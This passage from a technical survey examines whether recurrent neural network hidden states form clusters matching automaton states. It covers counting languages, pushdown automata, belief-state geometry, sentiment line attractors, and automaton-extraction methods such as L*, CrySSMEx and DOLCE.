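A standard example is the language $a^nb^n$, in which every string has some number of a's followed by equally many b's, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. A network reading the a's has to count them, because each count requires a different number of b's. For example, bb completes a string in the language after aa, but not after aaa. In general, $b^n$ completes a string after $a^n$ but not after $a^m$ whenever $m$ and $n$ differ. No two counts are therefore equivalent, so the language has infinitely many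 classes of equivalent inputs.

Suppose an analyst divides the hidden states into $K$ clusters. There are $K+1$ strings from $a$ to $a^{K+1}$, so two of them, $a^m$ and $a^n$, must lead to hidden states in the same cluster. A machine that treats this cluster as a single state gives the same answer to $a^mb^n$ and $a^nb^n$, and one of those answers is wrong. The proof holds for any network and any clustering algorithm.

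A large enough $K$ can still cover all strings up to a given length. Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, point out that a finite automaton needs only 22 states if no string has more than ten a's. Eleven states record the number of a's so far, from zero to ten. After the first b, ten more record how many b's are still to come, from nine to zero. The last is a dead state. For strings with at most $N$ a's, the automaton needs $2N+2$ states, so it grows with the longest string the analyst wants to cover.

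Casey showed in a corollary that a network with noise of a fixed size can recognise only regular languages, so a real network can count only as far as its precision allows.

### Memory with a stack

A pushdown automaton can recognise $a^nb^n$ by adding an item to its stack for each a and removing one for each b, as with the record of Kolen's dots. It also has a finite set of control states, called locations. Each move depends on the location, the next symbol and the top item on the stack. For $a^nb^n$, the automaton changes location at the first b so that it can reject any later a. The automaton's full state is its location and the contents of its stack, which can grow without limit.

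The languages that pushdown automata recognise are called context-free. Another example is the language of balanced brackets, such as (()()). With one kind of bracket, all the items on the stack are alike, so a counter could replace the stack. With two kinds, the stack must record the order in which the brackets opened, because ([ has to end with ]) and [( with )].

### Clusters in networks trained on context-free languages

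Muškardin and colleagues repeated their clustering experiment on 15 context-free languages, including variants of $a^nb^n$ and of balanced brackets. They trained 600 networks, all more than 80% accurate, and recorded the automaton's location and stack alongside each hidden state.

They compared the clusters with the automaton's state, summarised in three ways: by its location alone, by its location and the length of the stack, and by its location and the top item. Using the full contents of the stack would have produced a very large number of automaton states, making the hidden states superficially easy to separate without giving a useful summary of the network. The table shows how many of the 600 networks each method separated perfectly.

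| Summary of the automaton's state | Logistic regression | K-means, $k = 8n$ | Mean weighted ambiguity for k-means | Mean shift, narrowest bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location only | 43 | 10 | 0.245 | 260 |
| Location and stack length | 30 | 16 | 0.234 | 81 |
| Location and top item | 35 | 16 | 0.241 | 66 |

K-means with $k = 8n$ was perfect in less than 3% of networks here, compared with 58% for regular languages, where its mean weighted ambiguity was 0.018. Logistic regression fell from 91% to at most 7%. Mean shift again had the best scores, but it hardly grouped the hidden states, producing about 1,120 clusters on average.

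The counting argument alone doesn't explain these results. If the test words again had at most 15 symbols, they could reach no more than 31 classes of equivalent inputs in $a^nb^n$. For the summary by stack length, Muškardin and colleagues set $n$ to three times the number of locations, so k-means had 48 clusters even for an automaton with two locations. That is enough for each class to have its own cluster, but k-means mostly did not find such a division.

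Because the scores in the three rows are similar, Muškardin and colleagues conclude that stack information has little influence on the hidden states compared with location. This conclusion is doubtful, because ambiguity scores are not directly comparable between automata with different numbers of states.

Ambiguity was also unrelated to accuracy, with a correlation of −0.01, compared with −0.80 for regular languages. Part of the difference may come from the range of accuracies, since the regular set included some networks that had failed to learn and the context-free set did not. High accuracy may also be weaker evidence of learning for the context-free languages. If the researchers drew random words of a's and b's with evenly spread lengths from 1 to 15, about 98% of the words would fall outside $a^nb^n$, and a network could pass the 80% threshold by rejecting every word.

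### Do these results falsify the hypothesis?

Muškardin and colleagues write that the result "can be considered a falsification of the clustering hypothesis" for these languages. But a score can also be low because the network's clusters match a different automaton from the one used for comparison. A regular language has only one minimal automaton to compare the clusters with, whereas a context-free language has no unique minimal pushdown automaton. Different machines for the same context-free language can vary in which information they record in the location and which on the stack.

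The usual machine for $a^nb^n$ adds an item to the stack for each a. An alternative machine adds an item for every other a and uses its location to record whether the count is even or odd. Both accept the same strings. A cluster that contains the hidden states for aa and aaa is pure when the states are labelled by the usual machine's locations, but mixed when they are labelled by the alternative machine's. A network that stores the count as a position along a line would also fail the linear test against the alternative machine, because even and odd counts alternate along the line.

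The researchers gave k-means extra clusters partly to allow for alternative representations. Extra clusters help when a network represents the same automaton state in several ways. But if there are fewer clusters than counts, some counts must share a cluster, and the choice of automaton determines which of these mixtures the score penalises.

Despite this objection, the low scores do show that the clusters missed distinctions that the languages require, even with an average of 131 clusters for the summary by stack length. Clusters that separated all the inequivalent inputs in the sample would have been pure by the standard of any automaton without duplicate states. The experiment fairly counts as a "falsification" of the claim that clusters match the states of a given pushdown automaton. But the word is too strong for the broader claim that nearby hidden states have similar futures, because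 the experiment did not measure that.

### Counting by approaching a point

Researchers found that small networks trained on $a^nb^n$ can count in an orderly way without their hidden states forming clusters. In a toy version, a single hidden unit starts at 1, halves its value for each a and doubles it for each b. The string aaa takes it to 0.125, and three b's bring it back to 1, where the output map signals the end of the string.

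In this network, the counts 1, 2 and 3 correspond to the values 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and the values get closer together as the count rises. The values for 6 and 7 differ by less than 0.008. Any algorithm that groups points within a fixed distance of each other will therefore put all the high counts into one cluster, although no two of them are equivalent. Noise of 0.01 would also mix up these high counts.

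Wiles and colleagues describe an Elman network with two hidden units that works in much the same way. It was trained to predict the next symbol in a series of strings from the language. It can't predict the first b, because the number of a's is arbitrary, but it can predict the remaining b's and the a that begins the next string. While the network reads a's, its hidden state approaches a fixed point, a vector that the update for a leaves unchanged. Each a moves the state to the other side of this point and multiplies its distance from the point by about 0.78. The first b moves the state close to a different fixed point, which repels it. Each further b moves the state to the other side of that point and multiplies the distance by 1.36. The product of the two factors is about 1, so the state takes as many steps to move away from the second point as it took to approach the first. The last b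 moves the state across the boundary at which the network starts to predict an a.

Networks trained on strings with up to 11 a's often handled 12 or 13, and one reached 18. With a different training method, which kept a change to the weights only if it improved predictions, one network trained on up to 42 a's handled up to 49. The pair of matching fixed points explains why that network continued to work beyond 42. An automaton with 100 states could also describe the network's behavior up to 49, but that description would be longer and wouldn't explain why the network generalized.

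The same mechanism extends to $a^nb^nc^n$, a context-sensitive language that no pushdown automaton can recognize. Networks with two or three hidden units learned to predict it. As such a network reads the b's, its hidden state moves away from a fixed point in one direction, which counts down the a's, and towards the fixed point in another, which prepares the count for the c's. A pushdown automaton is therefore not always a natural standard for what a recurrent network learns.

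Different networks may also arrange the same counts differently. Bodén and Blair (2003), in *Learning the Dynamics of Embedded Clauses*, trained 1,200 second-order networks with two hidden units on $a^nb^n$ with up to ten a's. About 150 succeeded. Roughly 80% of these counted by oscillating from side to side, as in the Elman network, and 15% by spiralling. In a spiralling network, the hidden state spirals in towards a fixed point during the a's, then spirals out around a nearby one during the b's. The oscillating networks generalised to an average of about 19 a's, compared with 13 for the spiralling ones.

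Bodén and Blair then trained both types further on balanced brackets, with a for an opening bracket and b for a closing one. The strings aaa and aaaaabb are equivalent in this language because both leave three brackets open. Spiralling networks give them nearly the same hidden state, while oscillating networks put them in different parts of the space. An analyst would therefore find one group of hidden states for each count in a spiralling network and two in an oscillating one. On 100 new test strings, oscillating networks averaged 78 correct and spiralling networks 52, though the best oscillating network made no errors.

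### A stack inside one number

A network can store a whole stack by the same principle of ever finer distances. Bodén and Blair compare their networks with a construction by Siegelmann and Sontag, which encodes a stack of 0s and 1s as

$z = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \dfrac{2s_i + 1}{4^i}$

where $s_1$ is the top item, $s_2$ the one below it, and so on. Adding a 0 changes $z$ to $z/4 + 1/4$, and adding a 1 changes it to $z/4 + 3/4$. For example, an empty stack has the value 0. Adding a 0 gives 0.25, and adding a 1 on top of it gives 0.8125. To remove the 1, the network multiplies by 4 and subtracts 3, which restores 0.25.

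This code does have clusters. Stacks with a 0 on top have values from 0.25 to 0.5, and stacks with a 1 on top have values from 0.75 to 1. Each group divides again according to the next item, and so on down the stack. Two clusters are enough to read the top item, and four are enough to read the top two items of any stack that has at least two. No finite number is enough to read every stack to the bottom. If such a network were scored on how well its clusters reveal the stack, it would score perfectly on the top item and badly on stack length, even though it stores the whole stack.

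The networks that Bodén and Blair trained divide their space in a similar way, but their weights are not precise enough to do so indefinitely.

### Counting in LSTM cells

An LSTM can count without packing its hidden states more and more tightly, because the numbers in its memory cell can grow without limit. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (2018) explains how the gates let it count. In each step, the network multiplies a number in the cell by a "forget" gate and adds a new value multiplied by an "input" gate. When the forget gate is at 1, the number goes up or down by one if the input gate is at 1 and the new value is +1 or −1, and stays the same if the input gate is at 0. GRUs and Elman networks with tanh keep every hidden unit between −1 and 1, so with finite precision they cannot count without limit.

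If the gates work exactly, the cell holds the same value for all inputs with the same count, and the values for neighbouring counts are one unit apart. These values form tight, pure clusters, but the number of clusters grows with the length of the strings, so the hypothesis fails only in its claim that there are few clusters.

An analyst should cluster the memory cell along with the hidden vector, because high counts are almost indistinguishable in the hidden vector alone. *Precision, Stability, and Generalization* (2024) found that the hidden vector of an LSTM trained on $a^nb^n$ reaches its limits before the count is complete. The hidden vector depends on the tanh of the cell, which is 0.995 for a count of 3 and 0.999 for a count of 4.

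Networks do worse, however, on languages that need a stack. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019) reports that LSTMs can learn balanced brackets of one kind, which need only a counter, but that LSTMs, GRUs and Elman networks all failed with two kinds, which need a stack. *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (2019) proves that an LSTM with finite precision cannot recognise, on arbitrarily long inputs, the language in which a string is followed by a marker and then its own reversal. For languages that need a stack, mixed clusters may therefore reflect what a network has failed to learn as well as how it organises its memory.

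### Degrees of belief

Some tasks have no certain answer. In a hidden Markov process, an unseen state changes at random and produces the symbols that the network reads. The best possible predictor keeps a probability for each possible state of the process and updates these probabilities after every symbol. The set of probabilities is called a belief state.

For example, suppose a process has two hidden states, A and B. State A produces 0 with probability 0.8 and 1 with probability 0.2, and state B has these probabilities swapped. After each symbol, the process switches state with probability 0.1. At the start, A and B are equally likely, and the first symbol is 0.

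1. Multiply the probability of each state by its chance of producing a 0. This gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for A and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for B.
2. Divide by the total, 0.5, to get 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B.
3. Allow for a switch. The probability of A is now 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and that of B is 0.26.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write the whole update as

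$\eta' = \dfrac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$

Here $\eta$ is the old belief as a row of probabilities, and $\eta'$ is the new one. The table $T^{(x)}$ gives the probability that the process produces symbol $x$ and moves from one given state to another. $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator is the total probability of $x$.

A second 0 raises the probability of A from 0.74 to 0.84, while a 1 lowers it to 0.43. Longer strings keep producing new values, which come arbitrarily close to every number between about 0.13 and 0.87. If $p$ is the probability of A, the next symbol is 0 with probability $0.2 + 0.6p$, so different beliefs give different predictions. A process with only two hidden states therefore has infinitely many classes of equivalent inputs, with no gaps between them.

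Mixing two beliefs in one cluster does less harm than mixing two counts. If $p$ is 0.74 after one input and 0.75 after another, the probability of a 0 is 0.644 and 0.650 respectively. A machine that treats the two beliefs as the same will be slightly wrong about both, whereas a machine that treats seven a's and eight as the same will give a completely wrong answer. A coarse division may be a reasonable approximation for beliefs, although strict purity is impossible.

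Even a coarse division of belief states can produce an enormous number of combinations. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) considers a network that tracks the order of ten objects from incomplete information. The probabilities of finding each object in each place are determined by 81 independent numbers, and dividing each into ten levels gives $10^{81}$ combinations. The paper also notes that with a deterministic automaton the belief is always certain, so there is only one belief state for each automaton state. This makes regular languages an unusually favourable case for clustering.

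### Belief states inside trained networks

To test whether networks represent these beliefs, Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict symbols from a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols. Each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about one state, and the possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. They used linear regression to find the two-dimensional projection of the network's 64-dimensional activations that best matched the true beliefs, and the same fractal appeared in it.

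The pattern emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when the researchers fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression sent every point to the centre of the triangle, so the method does not produce the fractal from just any set of activations.

In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) extended the test to Elman networks, GRUs and LSTMs. In their version of Mess3, the hidden state stays the same 90% of the time and produces its own symbol 85% of the time. They also used three processes that no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can produce, although a few continuous numbers are enough to describe the beliefs. A linear map recovered the beliefs from every type of network. For LSTMs and transformers, the similarities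 between pairs of recovered beliefs matched those between the true ones with an $R^2$ of 0.99 to 1.00, where 1 is a perfect match.

Kolen's argument makes a comparison with untrained networks important here. Updating a belief applies one map per symbol, as an iterated function system does, so strings with the same recent symbols tend to produce similar beliefs. They also tend to produce similar states in random networks. Riechers and colleagues ran the same regression on networks with random weights and found much larger errors. On one process, training reduced the error by more than 80%.

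However, *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) points out that no linear test on Mess3 can distinguish whether a network represents beliefs or next-symbol probabilities, because each is a linear function of the other. The same is true of the example with states A and B. The paper examined ready-made language models on 40 hidden Markov processes. Where the beliefs contain more information than the next-symbol probabilities, the models' activations did too, by a corresponding amount.

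Shai and colleagues had already found such a case when they trained a transformer on a process like Elman's stream of bits, in which two random bits precede a third that depends on whether they differ. Many belief states for this process give the same prediction for the next bit but different ones for later bits. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states ($R^2$ = 0.95) far better than they matched distances between next-bit predictions (0.31). Although the process involves uncertainty, it has only 36 belief states rather than a continuum, so a finite set of clusters could represent them all.

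None of these studies tested clustering directly. A linear regression selects the directions that match the beliefs, while a clustering algorithm uses distances in the full space, where other directions may matter more. The results show that networks can carry finely graded information in an orderly form, but they don't rule out clusters in the rest of the hidden state, such as one for each recent symbol. *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* also found that the intermediate layers of transformers form fractals that are related to those of the ideal beliefs but differ from them.

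When a network generates symbols instead of predicting them, its hidden state can move continuously and still have distinct regions. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) trained recurrent networks to turn random noise into symbols with the same statistics as those from a hidden Markov process. The hidden state settled at a single point without noise, but with noise it moved around a stable orbit, and different stretches of the orbit favoured different symbols.

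### Film reviews along a line

Sentiment classification, the task that Muškardin and colleagues used to introduce the hypothesis, is the best-understood case in natural language. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained Elman networks, LSTMs, GRUs and a simpler gated network on three collections of reviews. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the hidden states.

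The researchers then searched for hidden vectors that the update leaves almost unchanged when the input is zero. They found about 500 in each type of network, arranged along a line. Words such as "amazing" push the hidden state towards one end of the line, words such as "horrible" push it towards the other, and neutral words hardly move it. The network in effect keeps a running total of favourable and unfavourable words.

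To measure how long the total lasts, Maheswaranathan and colleagues approximated the update near each point as linear. In a given direction, each step then multiplies a displacement by a factor $\lambda$, and the displacement lasts for roughly

$\tau = \left|\dfrac{1}{\ln|\lambda|}\right|$

words. A factor of 0.999 gives about 1,000 words. In the Yelp network, displacements along the line lasted about that long, much longer than the average review of 175 words. Displacements in most other directions faded quickly.

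These results support part of the hypothesis. If "great" and "awesome" push the hidden state by similar amounts, sentences that differ only in these words will lead to nearby points. But a continuous line has no natural cluster boundaries. K-means with $k = 2$ can divide it into a favourable half and an unfavourable half, which may be why automata with very few clusters imitated the review classifiers that Dong and colleagues studied so well. With more clusters, k-means cuts the line into shorter segments whose boundaries depend on $k$ and on the sample of reviews.

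A running total is only part of the mechanism, because it ignores word order and so can't handle "not bad". *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) trained a GRU on an artificial version of the task in which "not" reverses the sentiment of the next four words. The network again had a line of near-fixed points, but "not" also moved the hidden state away from the line, and this displacement faded within a few words. The network can therefore respond differently to the next word after two texts that put it at the same position along the line. One of the original networks, an Elman network trained on Yelp reviews, was also an exception because its hidden state oscillated.

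With more than two labels, the line becomes a higher-dimensional shape. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), networks that sort texts into $N$ categories generally keep their evidence on an $(N-1)$-dimensional simplex, which is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four.

Nobody can compute an ambiguity score for these networks, because there is no minimal automaton for reviews. Clusters matched the true states less well for context-free languages than for regular ones, and Muškardin and colleagues extrapolate from this, expecting the match to be worse still for natural language.

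The sentiment results cast doubt on this reasoning, at least for tasks of this kind. A classifier that ignores word order was 93.4% accurate on Yelp reviews, compared with 95.8% for the best recurrent network, and it beat all four types of network on IMDB reviews. The task therefore needs very little grammar, and a network can do well on it without anything like a stack. Clustering is difficult instead because sentiment is a matter of degree, so two reviews that differ slightly in warmth lead to slightly different points on the line.

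## Can a finite model be had without trusting the clusters?

K-means and regular grids divide up the hidden states without checking whether the network behaves the same way from every state in a cell. An analyst who doesn't trust such a division can still get a finite machine by grouping hidden states according to the outputs they lead to, or by ignoring the hidden states and learning from the network's outputs alone. If the network doesn't exist yet, its designer can also restrict it to a finite set of states.

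### Learning an automaton by querying the network

Weiss and colleagues use L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning an unknown regular language from two kinds of query. A membership query asks whether a string belongs to the language. An equivalence query proposes an automaton, and the reply is either "correct" or a counterexample, a string that the automaton gets wrong.

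L* groups inputs by the definition of equivalence, treating two inputs as reaching the same state until it finds a continuation after which their answers differ. On the three-0s language, it first finds that the empty string, 0 and 1 all belong, so it proposes a single state that accepts everything. If the counterexample is 000, L* then queries the prefixes of that string with different continuations, which gives this table.

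| Input | Nothing added | 0 added | 00 added | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty string | Accept | Accept | Accept | A |
| 0 | Accept | Accept | Reject | B |
| 00 | Accept | Reject | Reject | C |
| 000 | Reject | Reject | Reject | D |

The four rows are all different, so L* proposes four states. One counterexample was enough to find the minimal automaton.

The analyst can answer a membership query by running the trained network on the string. Equivalence queries are harder because nobody can compare an automaton with a network on every possible string. Weiss and colleagues answer them by building a second automaton from the network's hidden states and comparing it with the one that L* produces.

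1. Start with one cell that covers the whole space of hidden states.
2. Build the rival automaton from the current cells, following one representative vector per cell as Omlin and Giles did. Run the L* automaton on the same strings.
3. If the network and the L* automaton give different answers to a string, return it to L* as a counterexample.
4. If two strings reach the same cell but different states of the L* automaton, find a continuation that separates those two states. Add it to both strings and run the network on the results.
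5. If the network contradicts the L* automaton on either string, return that string as a counterexample. Otherwise the cell mixes hidden states with different futures, so split it.
6. Repeat until the two automata agree or time runs out, and keep the L* automaton.

For example, suppose L* has proposed the four-state automaton while all the hidden states are still in one cell. The empty string and 0 share that cell, but the L* automaton puts them in states A and B. The continuation 00 separates these states. The network accepts 00 and rejects 000, just as the L* automaton does, so the cell wrongly groups the two strings.

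Weiss and colleagues split a cell by fitting a support vector machine, a classifier that can draw a curved boundary and leaves as much room as possible on either side of it. Each split adds one cell, except the first, which cuts the space in two along each of ten dimensions, giving up to 1,024 cells. Without this finer initial division and a few extra test strings, the method often accepted the first small automaton that L* proposed, and accuracy fell sharply.

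### What the queries found

Weiss and colleagues recovered the correct automaton for all seven Tomita grammars from GRUs with 50 hidden units, in less than a second each. They then trained 180 two-layer GRUs and LSTMs on random languages whose automata had five or ten states, and limited each extraction to 30 seconds. In every group of networks that had reached 100% test accuracy, the extracted automata agreed with the networks on all the test strings, including random ones of 1,000 symbols.

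Quantisation did much worse on the same networks. Even with only two intervals per unit, it produced automata with as many as 100,000 states in 500 seconds, and for the larger networks these lacked the transitions needed to process most long strings. K-means with up to 31 clusters matched the query method on GRUs trained on the smaller automata, but was far less accurate on LSTMs and on networks trained on the larger automata. Weiss and colleagues don't explain the difference between GRUs and LSTMs, but it fits the later finding by Muškardin and colleagues that GRUs have the purest clusters.

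The query method depends much less on how the hidden states are arranged. When Weiss and colleagues replaced the rival automaton with a search through random strings, which doesn't use the hidden states, L* still recovered all seven Tomita grammars. When extraction ran out of time, the L* automaton was clearly more accurate than the rival one. The cells therefore serve mainly to find mistakes in the L* automaton. This doesn't require gaps between groups of hidden states, as long as nearby states behave alike often enough for a split to be useful.

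The hidden states were more useful for balanced brackets, where random strings rarely contain correctly nested pairs. The cells quickly produced short counterexamples, most of which added one more level of nesting to L*'s automaton. Near the end of one extraction, they also produced an unbalanced string that the GRU accepted, although it had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. An LSTM trained on email addresses classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly, but the method soon produced strings that the network misclassified, such as "25.net". For this network, k-means with up to 100 clusters produced an automaton that rejected every string.

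The two automata can agree without either matching the network. L* is also slow on badly trained networks, because it treats every irregularity in their outputs as part of the language. For networks that had failed to learn languages with ten states and ten symbols, raising the time limit from 50 to 1,000 seconds improved accuracy only slightly.

### Merging states that point the same way

The state-merging method of Merrill and Tsilivis, which Slimi and colleagues adapted, merges two states in the tree of recorded strings if the network gives the same answer at both and their hidden vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.99. Only the first condition concerns behaviour, and it covers only the current answer. In the three-0s language, A, B and C all accept, so only the cosine condition can prevent them from merging.

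A cosine threshold of 0.99 suits networks whose tanh units are close to their limits of −1 and 1. If all 100 units are exactly at a limit, two vectors that differ in a single unit have a cosine of 0.98, so the threshold merges only identical vectors.

Merrill and Tsilivis recovered the correct automaton from 300 recorded strings of ten symbols in every run for the first six Tomita grammars, and in three of five runs for the seventh. K-means with 20 clusters did as well on the first six but was only 57% accurate on the seventh. The threshold for merging states has to be strict. When they lowered it to 0.5 on the second grammar, the method merged so many states that the automaton accepted only the empty string.

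This method relies on the direction of the hidden vectors, so its success supports part of the hypothesis. In these networks, when hidden vectors were within about eight degrees of each other and gave the same answer, they seem to have come from equivalent inputs, at least on the recorded strings. The result doesn't require one group per automaton state, since minimisation removes any duplicates.

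Merrill and Tsilivis also found that the number of states left after merging tended to fall during training, long after the network had reached 100% accuracy. Van Rossem and Saxe observed similar mergers on the parity task, but Merrill and Tsilivis suggest a different cause, which is that growing weights push the units towards their limits.

### Splitting and merging by outputs

Jacobsson's CrySSMEx algorithm (Crystallizing Substochastic Sequential Machine Extractor) uses outputs more directly. It works on a recorded run of the network and starts with one region covering all the hidden states.

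1. Count which outputs and which next regions follow each combination of region and input symbol.
2. If a region's outputs are uncertain, take the symbol with the most uncertain output, and label the hidden states that received it by the output that followed. If only the next region is uncertain, label them by that instead.
3. Split the region so that hidden states with different labels are in different parts.
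4. Merge regions that the recorded data give no reason to distinguish.
5. Repeat until every output and every transition is certain.

The merging step ignores distance, so one region can consist of several separate pieces. Jacobsson argues that a good partition for extraction groups hidden states that behave alike, and that compactness matters less.

Jacobsson tested CrySSMEx on 100 networks, each with two hidden units, that had learned to predict $a^nb^n$ with up to ten a's. Every extracted machine had 11 states and reproduced all of its network's predictions on the recorded strings. Recognising these strings takes 22 states, but a machine that only has to predict symbols in valid strings can use the same state for "four a's so far" and "four b's to come". In one network Jacobsson plotted, some distant hidden states shared a region while some neighbouring ones did not. The machine was therefore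 small and accurate even though its states did not correspond to compact clusters. A regular grid needed at least 40 by 40 cells and typically gave 25 to 70 states.

CrySSMEx also extracted a machine from an untrained network with 1,000 hidden units and small random weights. Jacobsson fed the network 10,000 random symbols and recorded whether its output rose, fell or stayed the same. A machine with 19 states reproduced the whole record. The network's small weights made it a contraction, like Kolen's random networks. With larger random weights, the extracted machine sometimes seemed to grow without limit.

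In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici applied a version of the algorithm to a network that predicts the next word in sentences such as "boys that see girl like woman". The network's 1,000 recurrent units had fixed random weights, and training adjusted only the layers that received their output. Early in the extraction, machines with five and seven states showed that the network handled nouns in unfamiliar positions by almost always predicting "that", which is grammatical after any noun in these sentences. The machine became fully deterministic only after 38 rounds, and by then it was very hard to read. A transition that occurred only once could force a state to be split, so many states were based on little data.

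### Using only inputs and outputs

An analyst can also extract an automaton without using the hidden states. In *A Machine Learning Method for Extracting Symbolic Knowledge from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Vahed and Omlin (2004) argue that cluster analysis takes so much computation that analysts have to limit the number of clusters or the search through the hidden states. The extracted automaton may then classify some strings differently from the network, perhaps even strings in the training set. Vahed and Omlin instead record the network's output for every string up to a certain length and use an algorithm to infer an automaton from the strings and their outputs.

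According to Jacobsson, this method recovered the correct automaton more often than a clustering-based method did in a test on second-order networks trained on one random language with a ten-state automaton. Jacobsson also points out that the number of strings grows exponentially with their length. With two symbols there are 2,047 strings of up to ten symbols, but with a vocabulary of 30 words there are about 25 million strings of up to five words.

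*Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata* (2018) takes the same approach to networks that assign each string a number, such as a probability, instead of accepting or rejecting it. The method uses only queries to the network to learn a weighted automaton, which also assigns numbers to strings. The paper tests it on networks trained on 48 synthetic datasets and two real ones.

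A model of this kind can show which strings a network accepts and where the network departs from the intended language, and an analyst can check the model against a specification. But the model contains no information about how the network arranges its hidden states. For example, the original toy network for strings that end in 1 has evenly spaced hidden states, while the modified one has a wide gap between accepting and rejecting states. Without noise, both networks give the same answer to every string, so any method that uses only their answers must extract the same two-state automaton from both.

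An accurate extracted automaton is evidence that the network behaves like a finite machine on the strings tested, but it is not by itself evidence that the network's hidden states cluster. This is true whether the automaton comes from L*, which builds it from the network's outputs, from CrySSMEx, whose regions can be scattered, or from k-means, which can divide hidden states that have no gaps between them.

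Testing the hypothesis requires looking at the hidden states, and an automaton learned from the network's answers alone could help. An analyst could run it alongside the network, label each hidden state with the automaton's current state, and compute how mixed the labels are within each cluster. The analyst would not need to know the minimal automaton for the intended language, and would judge the clusters by the language the network actually accepts.

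### Networks with discrete states built in

Clusters are easier to rely on when the network's design forces them. Zeng and colleagues' modified network rounds every hidden unit to one of two levels. With four hidden units, it has at most 16 possible states, so its states can't drift on long strings as those of their ordinary networks did.

Training such a network is difficult because rounding produces flat stretches where gradient descent has no slope to follow. Zeng and colleagues used the slope of the smooth sigmoid function instead. They also tried adding the rounding to an ordinary network after training. Its accuracy on the training strings dropped from 100% to 85%, and it did even worse on longer strings. The ordinary network had visible clusters, but not where the rounding required them.

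Das and Mozer, in *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction*, let the network learn where its discrete states should be. Their design, called DOLCE, assumes that the task needs a finite set of true states $c_1, c_2, \dots$ and that each hidden vector $h$ is one of these plus random noise caused by inaccurate weights. Before the next step, the network replaces $h$ with an average of the true states, weighted by how probable each one is given $h$:

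$\hat{h} = \sum_i c_i\,P(i \mid h)$

Here $P(i \mid h)$ is larger when $h$ is close to $c_i$ and when state $i$ is common. The assumed amount of noise shrinks as the training error falls, which makes the replacement sharper. For example, in a network with one hidden unit and two equally common states at 0.2 and 0.8, a value of 0.4 hardly changes if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, but moves to about 0.2 if the standard deviation is 0.1. The change is gradual, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust the states along with the weights. Training starts with more states than necessary and adds a penalty that tends to remove the surplus.

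Das and Mozer compared DOLCE with three alternatives on the Tomita grammars: an ordinary recurrent network, a network with rigid rounding like that of Zeng and colleagues, and a network whose hidden states they clustered only after training. DOLCE made fewer errors on 3,000 new strings per language. They explain that clustering after training works less well because ordinary training doesn't take the later clustering into account, so the hidden states may not form natural clusters. The result is consistent with this explanation, but the experiment measured accuracy, not whether the hidden states formed clusters. The training sets had at most 150 strings, and restricting a network to a few states may help it generalise from so little data whether or not an ordinary network forms clusters.

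A later design, in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions* (2022), encourages a network to move between a finite number of learned states. *DeepDFA* goes further and directly trains a relaxed, probabilistic automaton.

Kolen objected that an analyst's way of dividing the hidden states can impose a finite form on the extracted machine. In these networks, the designer imposes it before training. The states are real, because each step depends only on the current state and the next symbol, so hidden states in one group can't later diverge. But since the designer required a finite set of states, finding one after training is little evidence that ordinary networks form clusters.

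Good performance does not show that the task itself has finitely many states. Das and Mozer also applied DOLCE to noisy records of software development, which they thought a finite machine was unlikely to describe compactly. In early results, DOLCE's predictions were still at least three times as accurate as those of a standard recurrent network.
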